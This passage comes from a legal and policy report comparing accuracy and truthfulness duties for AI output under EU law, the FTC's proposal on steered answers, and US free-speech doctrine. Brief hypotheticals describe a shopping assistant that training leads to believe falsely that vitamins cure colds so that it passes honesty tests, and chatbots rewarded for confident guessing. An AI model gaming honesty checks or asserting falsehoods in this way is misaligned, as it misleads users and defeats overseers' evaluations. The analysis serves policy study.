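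A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess under certain EU product laws. Most diagnostic software qualifies because the Medical Device Regulation requires such an assessment. The Commission has proposed letting more medical software into class I, which would also remove that software from the AI Act's high-risk class.

A system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines would exempt some tools that summarise medical reports for an official who reviews them. Credit models rarely qualify, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people.

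General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. According to William Fry, the same draft guidelines treat a whole system as high-risk if its broad purpose includes a high-risk use. A provider might avoid this by forbidding such uses. If a lender still used the chatbot to score loan applicants, the lender would take over the provider's duties under the Act. From December 2027, when the rules for credit scoring apply, the original provider will have to cooperate in such cases, for instance by sharing known failure modes, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

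### What "appropriate" accuracy means

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life, but it sets no numerical level. The Commission's explanatory *Recital 74* ties the level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

The provider initially chooses the accuracy measure and level, and must declare both in the instructions for use. The choice of measure can matter more than the level. Suppose a company tests two credit models on 10,000 past loans, of which 500 ended in default.

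| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters it would have refused | 0 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
| Good borrowers it would have refused | 0 of 9,500 | 950 of 9,500 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 89% |

Model A has the higher overall accuracy, but it is useless because it approves everyone. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the "relevant" metrics, which here should include the first two rows. A lender cares most about the first, and an applicant who would have repaid cares about the second. The Act does not rank these two metrics. The test also covers only people who got a loan, since nobody can know whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

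Article 15 also requires robustness, which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets as resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. For example, a credit model trained on data from years of full employment might become much less accurate in a recession.

The Commission must encourage benchmarks, and European standards bodies are writing technical standards, both of which can influence the provider's choice. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. A standard can hardly set one accuracy percentage for every credit model or scan reader, so it is more likely to specify how to choose and test a measure. An outside body checks medical devices before sale, but providers of credit, insurance and court systems assess their own. A national authority can later disagree and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of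 its worldwide turnover, with lower limits for small companies.

Like the FDA's approach to diagnostic software, this requires evidence that suits the purpose. But the FDA examined the IDx-DR trial before the product went on sale, whereas a European authority might first look at a credit model after lenders had used it to refuse loans to thousands of people.

### New dates for the high-risk rules

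Article 15 does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply to the uses on the list from 2 August 2026, and to products such as medical devices a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published on 24 July, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its recitals cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

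Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that lawfully sells one copy of a credit model in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may favour old models over better ones, because a provider would lose it by redesigning its model to be more accurate.

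The amendment also lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15, if product law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, and medical devices are an obvious candidate.

### Compensation for injuries from defective software

The new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, may help a patient injured by an AI system's wrong answer. Neither the GDPR nor Article 15 was designed for that case. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and its definition of a product includes software, according to the European Parliament's summary. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. The developer counts as the manufacturer.

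Suppose a chatbot tells a woman who takes a blood thinner that ibuprofen is safe for her, and she has a serious bleed. She would have to prove that the chatbot was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the provider was careless, the point on which Walters's case failed in Georgia. A court can order the provider to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the provider refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, so it may eventually be easier to sue over a medical device that falls short of Article 15.

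Software is defective if it does not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a wrong answer is not automatically a defect. A provider could argue that everyone expects some errors from a chatbot. The provider cannot exclude its liability by contract, although a clear warning may affect what people are entitled to expect. It may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

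It is less certain that a chatbot's answer counts as part of the product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive keeps this distinction by stating in its recitals that information is not a product. A provider would compare its chatbot to the newspaper. An injured user could answer that the newspaper only carried an author's words, whereas the software composed the advice itself, so the fault lay in how it worked. This argument seems stronger for software sold to give medical advice than for a general-purpose chatbot, but courts have yet to decide.

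The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) compensates only individuals, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. Discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself, and purely financial losses are not covered. According to the recitals, someone with such a loss can still sue under national law for breach of contract or negligence.

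### Wrong answers that each law catches

The table shows how the three laws would apply to the kinds of errors in earlier cases if those errors all happened in the EU after the high-risk rules began to apply.

| Error | GDPR accuracy principle | AI Act, Article 15 | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot calls a named man a murderer | Yes | No | Only for medically recognised psychological harm, if at all |
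| A credit file contains a stranger's missed payment | Yes | No | No |
| A credit model misjudges many applicants | Unclear, since a score is a prediction | Yes | No |
| Diagnostic software often misses tumours | Only for errors in a patient's record | Yes | Yes, if a defect injures a patient |
| A chatbot gives a dangerous dose for a drug | Usually not | No, unless it is a medical device | Perhaps, if someone is injured |
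| A chatbot leaves out the tax on a pension withdrawal | No | No | No |
| A lawyer's tool invents a case | No | No | No |

Other rules may apply to the last two rows, since a pension company has duties to its customers and a lawyer has duties to the court. If a business's own chatbot misled customers, a consumer association could also use unfair competition law, as in the Hamm case. Cai writes in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* that courts in China, Germany and the United States are increasingly holding AI providers responsible for managing hallucinations.

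But if the pension answer comes from a general-purpose chatbot, the user may have no claim under any of the three laws, even after losing thousands of euros. The same is true when a chatbot gives a student a false account of a historical event or a voter the wrong unemployment figure. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell consider this a gap in the law.

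## Proposals for one general duty of truthfulness

Unlike most existing accuracy duties, three proposals for AI would apply to answers on any subject. Two, from academics, would hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness. The third, which the FTC made in July 2026, would treat it as deception when a company secretly steers a model's answers away from accuracy.

### Negligent falsehoods

In *Truthful AI*, Owain Evans and seven colleagues proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this.

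The definition refers to likelihood because the people judging an answer often cannot be certain of the truth either. The acceptable level of doubt depends on the setting and on how confident the answer sounds. If an app has grounds for only 70% confidence that a mushroom is edible, "This is safe to eat" would fail the test, but "This may be a chanterelle, but I can't rule out a poisonous lookalike" could pass.

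Whether a falsehood is negligent depends on what information the system had and what AI could do at the time. Repeating a forged document is not negligent if the system had no reason to doubt it. The system's reason for making a statement is irrelevant, so nobody has to prove that it intended to deceive.

This test would have given Mark Walters, the radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation, a way to get the evidence he lacked of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done. An evaluator could have given the same lawsuit to other models of the time and checked whether they also accused him of embezzlement. But if every model made the same mistake, companies could use that as an excuse, which is similar to Goldman's fear about OpenAI setting its own standard of care. *Truthful AI* partly answers this by suggesting that some uses are dangerous enough to require a minimum level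 of truthfulness, even if companies would have to wait until a model could reach it.

Evans and his colleagues call a system truthful if it states only what is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. An honest system whose beliefs were all correct would therefore also be truthful.

Proposals for a general duty would enforce truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because nobody can reliably tell what a language model believes, or whether it has beliefs at all. Training could also give a model false beliefs that help it earn rewards. Suppose a company rewards a shopping assistant for selling vitamins and for passing honesty tests. The assistant could do well at both by coming to believe that vitamins cure colds. A truthfulness test would catch this false claim, which an honesty test would miss because the assistant believes it.

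A system that refused every question would be perfectly truthful, so developers would also have to aim for useful answers. The standard does not cover true statements that mislead. The man in Leeds who learns that a quarter of his pension is tax-free, but not that he will owe tax on the rest, has been told nothing false. The proposed remedy is to ask follow-up questions, such as "Would I change my mind if I spent a day looking into this?" A truthful assistant would have to say yes or admit that it did not know. This helps only people who suspect that something is missing.

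Two kinds of body could apply the standard. A certifier would test a system before release, and would need full access to it and a way to confirm that the company releases the version tested. An adjudicator would judge individual answers after someone complained, and would need a record of the conversation. Penalties would rise steeply with the seriousness of the falsehood and fall on the developer or on whoever deployed and instructed the system, depending on whose failure caused it. The scheme could be a voluntary certificate, a condition for entering an app store or a law.

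### Why AI might face a stricter standard than people

People can legally say many false things. Laws against falsehood usually require an intention to deceive, harm, or both, but a statement can be a negligent falsehood without either. *Truthful AI* gives two main reasons for holding AI to a stricter standard.

The usual restraints on human lying work badly on software. A court cannot easily find an intention to deceive in a language model, and reputational damage does not deter a model. A company telling a million lies through human staff needs many accomplices, any of whom might expose it, but it needs almost none if it uses AI.

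High standards of truthfulness should also be less burdensome to apply to AI than to people. Models may eventually make fewer mistakes than experts, and developers might build some that cannot lie even when instructed to. An evaluator can record and check a model's answers automatically, while doing this with people's statements would require constant surveillance. Restricting what software says also leaves people free to say what they like.

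The surveillance argument is weaker than it looks, because recorded conversations include what people tell chatbots about their debts and illnesses. Evans and his colleagues suggest that automated checking would keep most of this from human readers, but an adjudicator could hardly decide a complaint about a medical answer without seeing the question. Certification does not require records of private conversations, though it can miss errors that appear only in real use.

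### Careless speech

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell are less concerned with spectacular inventions than with small errors that only an expert would notice. Wachter and colleagues call this "careless speech". It is text that answers a factual prompt, that an average user would reasonably take as true, and that has at least one of seven faults:

- it contains false or invented facts
- it relies on a single viewpoint or school of thought
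- it leaves out context needed to interpret it
- it gives no sign of uncertainty where there is some
- it cites no sources
- it cites references that do not come from the material it claims to use
- it summarises a source inaccurately

The definition covers the pension answer, which is true but incomplete. It also covers many answers that seem harmless. If someone asks when President Kennedy died and a chatbot correctly replies "1963" without a source, the reply is careless speech on a literal reading. The researchers accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether a particular answer qualifies, which would be a serious problem if each answer could lead to a fine.

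Their argument for a new duty has five premises.

1. Language models produce careless speech because of how companies build them. Training favours statements that appear often, and human raters then reward answers that sound helpful. This premise has aged since 2024, when the examples came from GPT-3.5 and an early Bing chatbot. The best models now get far more facts right, although better recall does less to fix one-sided sources or missing context.
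2. People tend to believe fluent, confident text, and small-print warnings do little to stop them. The researchers cite psychological experiments but say that the link needs more study.
3. Careless speech harms individuals by misinforming them. It also harms society as errors enter the text used to train later models and majority accounts crowd out minority ones. The researchers concede that this second harm is slow and hard to measure, so a legislator would have trouble showing how much of it a new duty would prevent.
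4. Existing duties to tell the truth rarely reach the companies that provide chatbots.
5. Those companies increasingly do the work of libraries, teachers and reference books, and should take on similar responsibilities. European law allows limits on the freedom to run a business when the public interest justifies them. But the comparison with libraries supports a narrower duty than the researchers want, since a library must keep accurate records without vouching for every book on its shelves.

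The fourth premise is based on a long survey of European law. European human rights law protects incorrect as well as correct statements, and the European Court of Human Rights has held that people have no right to be free of false content. Some groups have stricter duties. Journalists should publish reliable information, advertisers may not mislead consumers, scientists must be truthful, and state education has to be objective, critical and pluralistic.

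Chatbot providers fit these categories poorly. They lack the editorial control that defines an audiovisual media service. A UNESCO recommendation on truthfulness in research covers only higher education. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, makes the largest ones tackle disinformation that users post, but a chatbot composes its own text. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, but does not require the models' answers to be true. The survey considered two liability directives in draft, one of which the Commission has since withdrawn. The other, the new Product Liability Directive, still requires a specific kind of injury, which careless speech seldom causes.

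The most promising precedent that Wachter and colleagues found was a German case about Google's autocomplete. When people typed a company chairman's name, Google suggested adding "fraud" and "Scientology", though he had no connection with either. The suggestions reflected other users' searches, but in 2013 the Federal Court of Justice found that they infringed his rights because users expect the suggested words to have some real connection with the name.

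The case supports the second premise well, since the judges thought even users who understood the software could be misled. It supports a general duty less well, because the chairman won on the grounds that the suggestions damaged his reputation. The court also required Google to act only after someone reported a problem, not to check its suggestions in advance.

The proposed duty would apply to providers of general-purpose models, specialised models and commercial products built from them. Providers would have to bring their models closer to established facts, draw on a wider range of sources and report publicly on how they did this. They would also have to consult people with different views on contentious topics. The duty would require a careful process but would not guarantee that any one answer is true. The proposal does not specify an error rate, a regulator or what a misinformed user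 could claim.

### The FTC's proposal on steered answers

The FTC released its proposal on 1 July 2026. President Trump had told the agency in December 2025 to explain the legal position of state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs of AI models" (FTC, 2026). Both of the agency's commissioners voted to seek comments, which were due by 31 July.

The proposal would apply the FTC's ordinary test for deception to the answers a model gives. The theory is that AI companies lead people to expect the most accurate answer the technology can provide, so a company deceives users if it steers its model towards some other goal without telling them and the difference matters to them. Unlike the cases against DoNotPay and Workado, this theory does not require an advertisement with a false claim about performance.

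The FTC is most concerned about ideology. Arnold & Porter (2026) quote its example of a developer who secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct perceived "historical injustices". The same reasoning could also apply to commercial motives, because it covers any objective that users did not request and would not reasonably expect.

This standard does not cover ordinary hallucinations (Inside Privacy, 2026). A company could therefore sell a model that is often wrong without breaching the standard, as long as it had not steered the model or made false claims about it. The FTC would also exempt steering for cybersecurity or away from speech that the Constitution does not protect, according to ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026).

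At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. Even a final version would not bind anyone directly. According to BCLP (2026), policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance, so the FTC would still have to prove each case under the existing statute.

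The three proposals would treat the same answers very differently.

| Answer | Negligent falsehood? | Careless speech? | Deceptive under the FTC's proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently invents a scientist's birthday | Yes, if AI of the time could have recognised the doubt | Yes | No, if it is an ordinary hallucination |
| Says a quarter of a pension is tax-free but omits the tax on the rest | No | Yes | No, unless the company steered it |
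| Gives accurate facts about headphones but mentions only its maker's brand | No | Probably | Possibly, if the company hid the steering |
| Correctly gives the year of Kennedy's death without a source | No | Yes, read literally | No |

### What companies lead users to expect

Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) reports that the FTC quotes AI companies' marketing to show that the companies promise the best answer possible within technical and resource limits. Its argument also relies on users' trust and their tendency not to check what they read, according to Steptoe (2026).

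This has some independent support from Wachter and colleagues, who collected companies' descriptions of their chatbots alongside the warnings. Microsoft compared Bing to "having a research assistant" and promised "an actual answer", but warned on its help page that the answers might be wrong. A user who read both could still assume that Microsoft was at least trying to be accurate.

Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objects that the proposal does not identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer. BCLP notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. The FTC can reply that it need not show that anyone was deceived, and that it asked for comments partly to learn about consumers' experiences. But Free Press (2026) points out that the FTC must still meet the rest of its usual test for deception.

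The FTC would have an easier case against some companies than others. A company that advertises "unbiased answers" and secretly trains its model to favour a political party has broken a fairly clear promise. Calling a chatbot "helpful" promises much less, and the FTC would have to persuade a court that the word implies "as accurate as possible on every subject".

### Whether any answer is unsteered

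Complaining that a company steered its model makes sense only if the model would otherwise have answered differently. ZwillGen argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI, because there is no unsteered version to compare with and many questions have no single best answer.

The technical point is right. After only its first stage of training, a language model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. If someone types "What is the capital of France?", it may add "What is the capital of Spain?", as though writing a quiz. Developers steer it into being a chatbot by choosing example conversations, telling raters what to reward and deciding what it should refuse.

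However, the FTC does not need an untouched model for its clearest cases. It could compare the answer with the facts, and the company's training instructions with what users would expect. If a company instructed raters in an internal document to reward a false date for a massacre, investigators would not have to know what the model would have said without that instruction. By contrast, few users would object to learning that a company had trained its chatbot to be polite.

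The objection is stronger when experts disagree. Suppose a user asks whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. One model starts with studies that found job losses, and another starts with studies that found little effect. Each developer chose raters who preferred the order its model uses. To call either answer a distortion, the FTC would have to decide which studies a fair summary should put first.

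### Hallucinations and design choices

The exemption for hallucinations seems to follow from the FTC's account of the promise. If companies promise the best answer within technical limits, an error caused by those limits does not break the promise.

In the comment that cited the Earnest student loan settlement, twenty-one state attorneys general objected that hallucinations may become a design choice. The research by Kalai and colleagues supports this objection, since developers choose how heavily to penalise wrong guesses. Developers also decide whether a model searches for sources and how much computing it uses on each question.

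Suppose a company finds that users leave when its chatbot declines to answer, so it rewards confident guessing. The chatbot then makes up someone's birthday. The user sees a hallucination, but the company has put keeping customers ahead of accuracy without telling anyone. The FTC's reasoning would seem to cover that decision even though its exemption excuses the false answer. A narrower exemption, for errors that remain after reasonable efforts to prevent them, would bring the proposal close to a negligence standard. It would also require the FTC to judge engineering decisions that have nothing to do with ideology.

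### How a company could disclose its aims

A company could avoid liability by telling users what its model is for. Arnold & Porter report that the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. A notice above every conversation, such as "This assistant answers from a Catholic perspective", might be enough, but a sentence in the terms of service would not.

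Disclosure is the strongest reply to the charge of censorship, because companies could still build models with any outlook they liked. It works well for a model with one unusual aim, but a general-purpose chatbot has dozens, including brevity, politeness, safety and avoiding libel, and users would soon stop reading a notice that listed them all. Lawyers are already advising companies to prepare. The law firm Steptoe suggests that companies consider whether their records identify competing objectives and whether users can tell when something other than accuracy comes first.

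### Whether the statement could override state law

The FTC's main target among state laws is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which originally included rules against "algorithmic discrimination". The FTC says that the Act appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output to serve the state's ideological aims. In its view, the doctrine of implied pre-emption means that federal law overrides such a state law wherever the two conflict, even though Congress never said so. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, a company could not defend itself by saying that it steered its model to comply with a state law. The Act is an odd example, since Colorado had already repealed its original rules (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

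The 21 attorneys general replied that an agency cannot override state law by issuing a policy statement. Their position is supported by *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), in which the Supreme Court declined to defer to the FDA's assertion, in the preamble to a rule, that its approval of drug labels blocked injury claims under state law. A court would look for a conflict between the state law and the federal statute itself, and would give the FTC's opinion only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

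The FTC's disclosure option also weakens its claim that state law conflicts with federal law. If Colorado required a company to adjust its model, the company could obey both laws by making the adjustment and telling users about it. The FTC would have to argue that the state law still frustrated the purpose of the federal ban on deception.

A rule against discrimination can make a model more accurate or less accurate. Suppose a hiring tool, trained on managers' past ratings, scores women ten points lower than their later performance justifies. Removing that ten-point penalty makes the tool more accurate. If a state instead required equal average scores regardless of the performance data, accuracy might fall. The FTC would need evidence about the particular adjustment to tell these cases apart.

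### Who would decide what is true

All three proposals face the objection that someone has to decide which answers are accurate. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) filed a joint comment against the FTC's proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations also asked the agency to withdraw the proposal.

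The FTC can answer that it would be judging whether companies had been open with their customers. That is true for a company caught hiding written instructions to distort the facts. In other cases, the agency would have to decide what the accurate answer was before it could show that steering had reduced accuracy. The risk is greater because the proposal came from a presidential order and singles out ideological distortion. A company unsure how officials would view its answers on race or climate might change them to match the government's opinions, even if the FTC never sued. A different administration could use the same statement to push companies the other way.

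In 2021, Evans and his colleagues warned that political interests might capture the bodies that judge truthfulness. They proposed that evaluators penalise only overconfidence on disputed questions. A model could be penalised for saying "Minimum wages never cost jobs", but not for saying that the evidence seems to show little effect and that many economists disagree. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They also proposed that evaluators publish their reasoning and reopen old decisions, so that mistakes did not become permanent.

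These rules would allow unpopular views, but evaluators would still have to decide which questions are open. A government that controlled the evaluators could declare its own position settled. Evaluators would also need to understand each subject at least as well as the models they judged, which becomes harder as models overtake human experts.

Wachter and colleagues reply that no public or private body should be the sole arbiter of truth. Their duty concerns how a provider finds and presents information, and they want the public involved in decisions about contentious topics. They also argue that private companies already make these decisions with little outside scrutiny, which is a fair answer to anyone who thinks providers would be neutral without such a duty. It is less helpful to a regulator when a provider has consulted widely and published its methods but still gives an answer the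 regulator thinks is wrong.

### American free-speech limits

A general duty would face an obstacle in the United States, where the First Amendment protects many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, a law that made lying about receiving military medals a crime. The defendant, a member of a California water board, had been convicted under that law for falsely claiming to hold the Medal of Honor.

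No single opinion had a majority, but four of the six justices refused to recognise a general exception for falsehood. They distinguished fraud, perjury and defamation, in which the lie causes a recognised harm or benefits the speaker. The other two applied a less demanding test and thought Congress could write a narrower law. Congress did so in 2013, limiting the crime to lying about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

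This creates a problem for a law against negligent falsehoods. Evans and his colleagues left out intention and harm to make the standard easier to apply, but American courts look for those elements before they let the state punish a lie. A fine for a chatbot's false statement about Napoleon that harmed nobody and brought no one any gain would be hard to defend. Someone the same chatbot had defamed would have a much stronger case.

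The FTC has a stronger position, because misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection. An advertisement that promises neutral answers is plainly commercial speech, but the chatbot's account of a war probably is not, even if the user pays for a subscription, just as a newspaper article does not become an advertisement because the paper costs money. The FTC would therefore have a safer case if it challenged the advertisement's broken promise rather than the chatbot's answer.

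The law is also unsettled on how far AI output counts as speech. Fentonmiller cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which gave video games full protection. He also relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's selection of posts as expression and rejected the idea that a state may rebalance private speech to suit its own views. A developer's choices about what a model should output resemble that selection. But in May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech. The ACLU (2026) argues in its comment to the FTC that some uses of AI are protected and others are not.

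The Supreme Court held in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) that speech does not lose First Amendment protection merely because the speaker is a professional, though states may regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech. The Court mentioned malpractice claims as a long-established example of such regulation.

In *Chiles v. Salazar*, Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who used only talk therapy, challenged a state law that forbids therapists to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. A federal appeals court upheld the law as a regulation of professional conduct, but the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles in March 2026. It held that the law, as applied to her talk therapy, regulated speech based on viewpoint, and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a stricter test.

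Under the ruling, patients can still bring malpractice claims, in which they must prove that careless advice injured them. But the ruling makes forbidding a particular opinion in professional advice riskier for states, and companies that sell AI therapy or legal help may try to rely on it. A state could more easily defend a rule requiring these companies to test their chatbots' error rates than one listing conclusions the chatbots may not reach.

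Voluntary certification would avoid most of these constitutional problems. A private body could publish a standard for negligent falsehoods, test the models that companies submitted and withdraw its certificate from those that got worse. An AI company with an unpopular outlook could still operate without the certificate. If a company displayed the certificate without earning it, the FTC could sue under existing deception law.

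## Tiered standards compared with a single duty

A law requiring AI systems to be truthful would add to a good deal of existing law. The following are the main accuracy duties that already apply to AI output or soon will.

| Who has the duty | What triggers it | Standard | How someone proves a breach | Remedy | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American brokers | Recommending an investment to a retail customer | Care, and the customer's best interest | Compare the recommendation with her circumstances | SEC penalty or arbitration claim | Chatbots whose providers are not brokers or advisers |
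| British financial firms | Messages and recommendations to customers | Fair, clear and not misleading; recommendations must be suitable | Compare the message with the facts and the customer's needs | FCA action or ombudsman award | General-purpose chatbots |
| American lenders | Refusing credit | The true principal reasons | Compare the notice with the lender's records | Regulator's action or damages | Applicants cannot see the records |
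| American credit bureaus | Reporting on a person | Reasonable procedures for accuracy | Show a false entry, poor procedures and harm | Damages | Errors that reasonable procedures miss |
| American device makers | Selling software meant for diagnosis or treatment | Evidence suited to the purpose and risk | Show a sale without FDA permission | Warning letter or court order | Products with no declared medical purpose |
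| Doctors | Treating a patient | What a competent doctor would do | Expert testimony and proof of harm | Damages or discipline | Errors a competent doctor would also miss |
| American lawyers | Signing a court filing | Reasonable inquiry and candour | Look up the citation | Fine, suspension or referral | Subtle errors that no lookup reveals |
| American advertisers | Making a factual claim about a product | No deception, and evidence beforehand | Compare the claim with the evidence | FTC order, sometimes with payment | Vague or modest claims |
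| Canadian businesses with chatbots | Giving customers information | Reasonable care | Show a wrong answer, carelessness, reliance and loss | Damages | Few rulings, none binding on other courts |
| Organisations under the GDPR | Using data about a living person | Accuracy, and every reasonable step to correct errors | Compare the data with the facts | Correction, fine or damages | Facts about anything except people |
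| Providers of high-risk AI in the EU, from December 2027 | Selling a system for a listed use | An "appropriate" level of accuracy | Examine the provider's tests | Fine | Most general-purpose chatbots |

Each duty depends on a role, such as doctor or lender, or on an activity, such as advertising a product. None covers every answer an AI system gives. Compliance with most of them also depends on the care someone took or the evidence they had. The main exceptions are the lender's duty to give true reasons and FINRA's ban on false statements in brokers' messages.

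Enforcement depends a lot on whether an outsider can find the breach. Anyone can look up a case cited in a brief, but a borrower cannot see the model used to refuse her a loan. This may help explain why courts have caught so many lawyers, although the duties on lenders and brokers are at least as strict.

### One error rate in two settings

In this invented example, a model gets 1% of its answers wrong, or 100 in 10,000. A lawyer who uses it for research catches 95 of those errors and misses five. Each missed error costs $4,000 in fines, wasted work and harm to clients' cases, for a total of $20,000. Consumers ask the same model 10,000 questions about money and don't check the answers, so they miss all 100 errors. At $1,000 each, those errors cost $100,000. A missed error costs four times as much in the lawyer's work, but the consumers' total loss is five times as large because they catch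 none of the errors.

Now suppose that the provider could halve the error rate by spending another $3 on computing for each answer.

| Per 10,000 answers | Lawyer | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at a 1% error rate | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Loss at a 0.5% error rate | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Saving from the better model | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Extra computing cost | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Net result | $20,000 worse off | $20,000 better off |

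A legal limit of 0.5% for every use would make the lawyer pay $30,000 to avoid $10,000 of harm. A limit of 1% for every use would spare her that expense, but the consumers would lose $50,000 that $30,000 of computing could have saved. If the two groups ask equal numbers of questions, the stricter limit is no better overall than the looser one, and separate limits would save $20,000 more than either for every 10,000 answers in each group.

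A single limit also has to apply to an average over some set of questions, which can hide a high error rate on one topic. Suppose 9,000 of the consumers' questions are easy and produce 10 errors, while the other 1,000 are about pension tax and produce 90. The model meets a 1% limit, yet it is wrong about pension tax 9% of the time. The provider could also lower its measured error rate by adding easy questions to the test.

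### The case for tiers

Supporters of tiered standards can point to differences in the stakes, in how much people rely on an answer and in how easy it is to check. They can also point to existing expert regulators.

Differences in stakes are a sound reason for tiered standards, since a bad insulin dose can kill and a bad film recommendation only wastes an evening. But they favour dividing tiers by the decision someone is about to make, while existing law mostly divides them by industry, which is only a rough guide to the stakes. Acne cream and blood thinners are both medicine, and someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot whether a mushroom is edible may be in more danger than a patient using either. Even a tier designed for risky uses can be too broad. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) criticises the EU's AI Act for demanding an appropriate level of robustness from every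 high-risk system, although only some of these systems end up in environments their makers did not intend.

How much people rely on an output is a good reason to tier standards, but existing law often ignores it. In Britain, a pension company with trained staff has strict duties, while few duties apply to a chatbot that people consult alone. American medical device law is better as written, because it exempts some software for doctors but not the same software for patients.

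A lenient standard for professionals also depends on them checking the AI's output. If the lawyer in the example caught only 75% of the errors, 25 would get through and cost $100,000, as much as the consumers lose. Her catch rate might well fall as the model improved and she saw fewer mistakes. A regulator that wanted to treat her tool leniently would therefore have to measure how well lawyers check its output.

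Checking costs money too. If the lawyer takes a minute per answer and her time costs $300 an hour, checking 10,000 answers costs $50,000. That is worthwhile at a 1% error rate, because her checks prevent $380,000 of losses. Once the model is wrong less than about once in 760 answers, the checks cost more than they save. A rule that required her to review every answer would need revisiting as models improved.

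The ease of checking varies as much as supporters of tiers suggest, but the differences do not match the divisions between industries. A clerk can confirm that a case exists, and a lender can rerun its model with one input changed, while the error rate of AI-written patient notes depends heavily on what researchers count as an error. A general-purpose chatbot's claim about a country's unemployment rate is easier to check than a doctor's choice of treatment, yet no regulator is responsible for the chatbot's claim.

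Existing regulators are probably the best practical reason for tiers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes horizontal instruments, which are specifically about AI and apply in any field, from sectoral ones, which govern a field such as health or finance and include provisions on AI. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had sectoral instruments that covered general-purpose AI, across nine sectors, and the other ten relied on horizontal instruments alone. A group of five sectoral instruments created no statutory duty, but the researchers still classed 15 of the group's 21 provisions as enforceable. In all five cases, a supervisor already oversaw the firms before general-purpose AI became an issue. A bank that faces the same examiners every year has reason to follow even their nonbinding guidance.

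However, a regulator with expertise may still not act. The CFPB understood complex credit models well enough to write two circulars about them, then withdrew both. Existing regulators also don't cover everything. A Lawfare post argues that a new digital agency should regulate AI only within the industries under its jurisdiction, as any sectoral regulator would, and should not oversee general-purpose providers. That would keep the agency's job manageable, but no regulator would be responsible for the mushroom question.

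### The case for one duty

A general duty would apply to regulated and unregulated providers alike, so a chatbot provider that the FCA does not regulate could be responsible for quoting an out-of-date tax rate. It would do less for the man in Leeds, who received a true but incomplete answer. To help him, the duty would have to cover misleading omissions, as the proposal on careless speech does, or Parliament would have to extend the suitability rules to chatbots.

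A single duty could also make disclaimers less useful to providers. At present a company can avoid some of the stricter rules by declaring that its product is not meant for diagnosis, or by forbidding high-risk uses. Wachter and colleagues collected examples of other warnings that leave the checking to users. In 2023 ChatGPT carried a notice that it might produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts. By May 2024 this had become a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, with the advice "Consider checking important information." Google offered a button for checking Gemini's answers against search results, but warned on its help page that "Gemini's double-check feature can make mistakes", which left users to verify both the check and the web page behind it.

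A duty that ignored the declared purpose would end the first kind of avoidance but might not end the second. If the test is what a reasonable user would expect, as in the FTC's proposal on steered answers, a prominent warning can still lower that expectation. A legislature would have to state that a general warning is no defence, and then decide how to treat specific, helpful ones such as "These are last year's tax rates."

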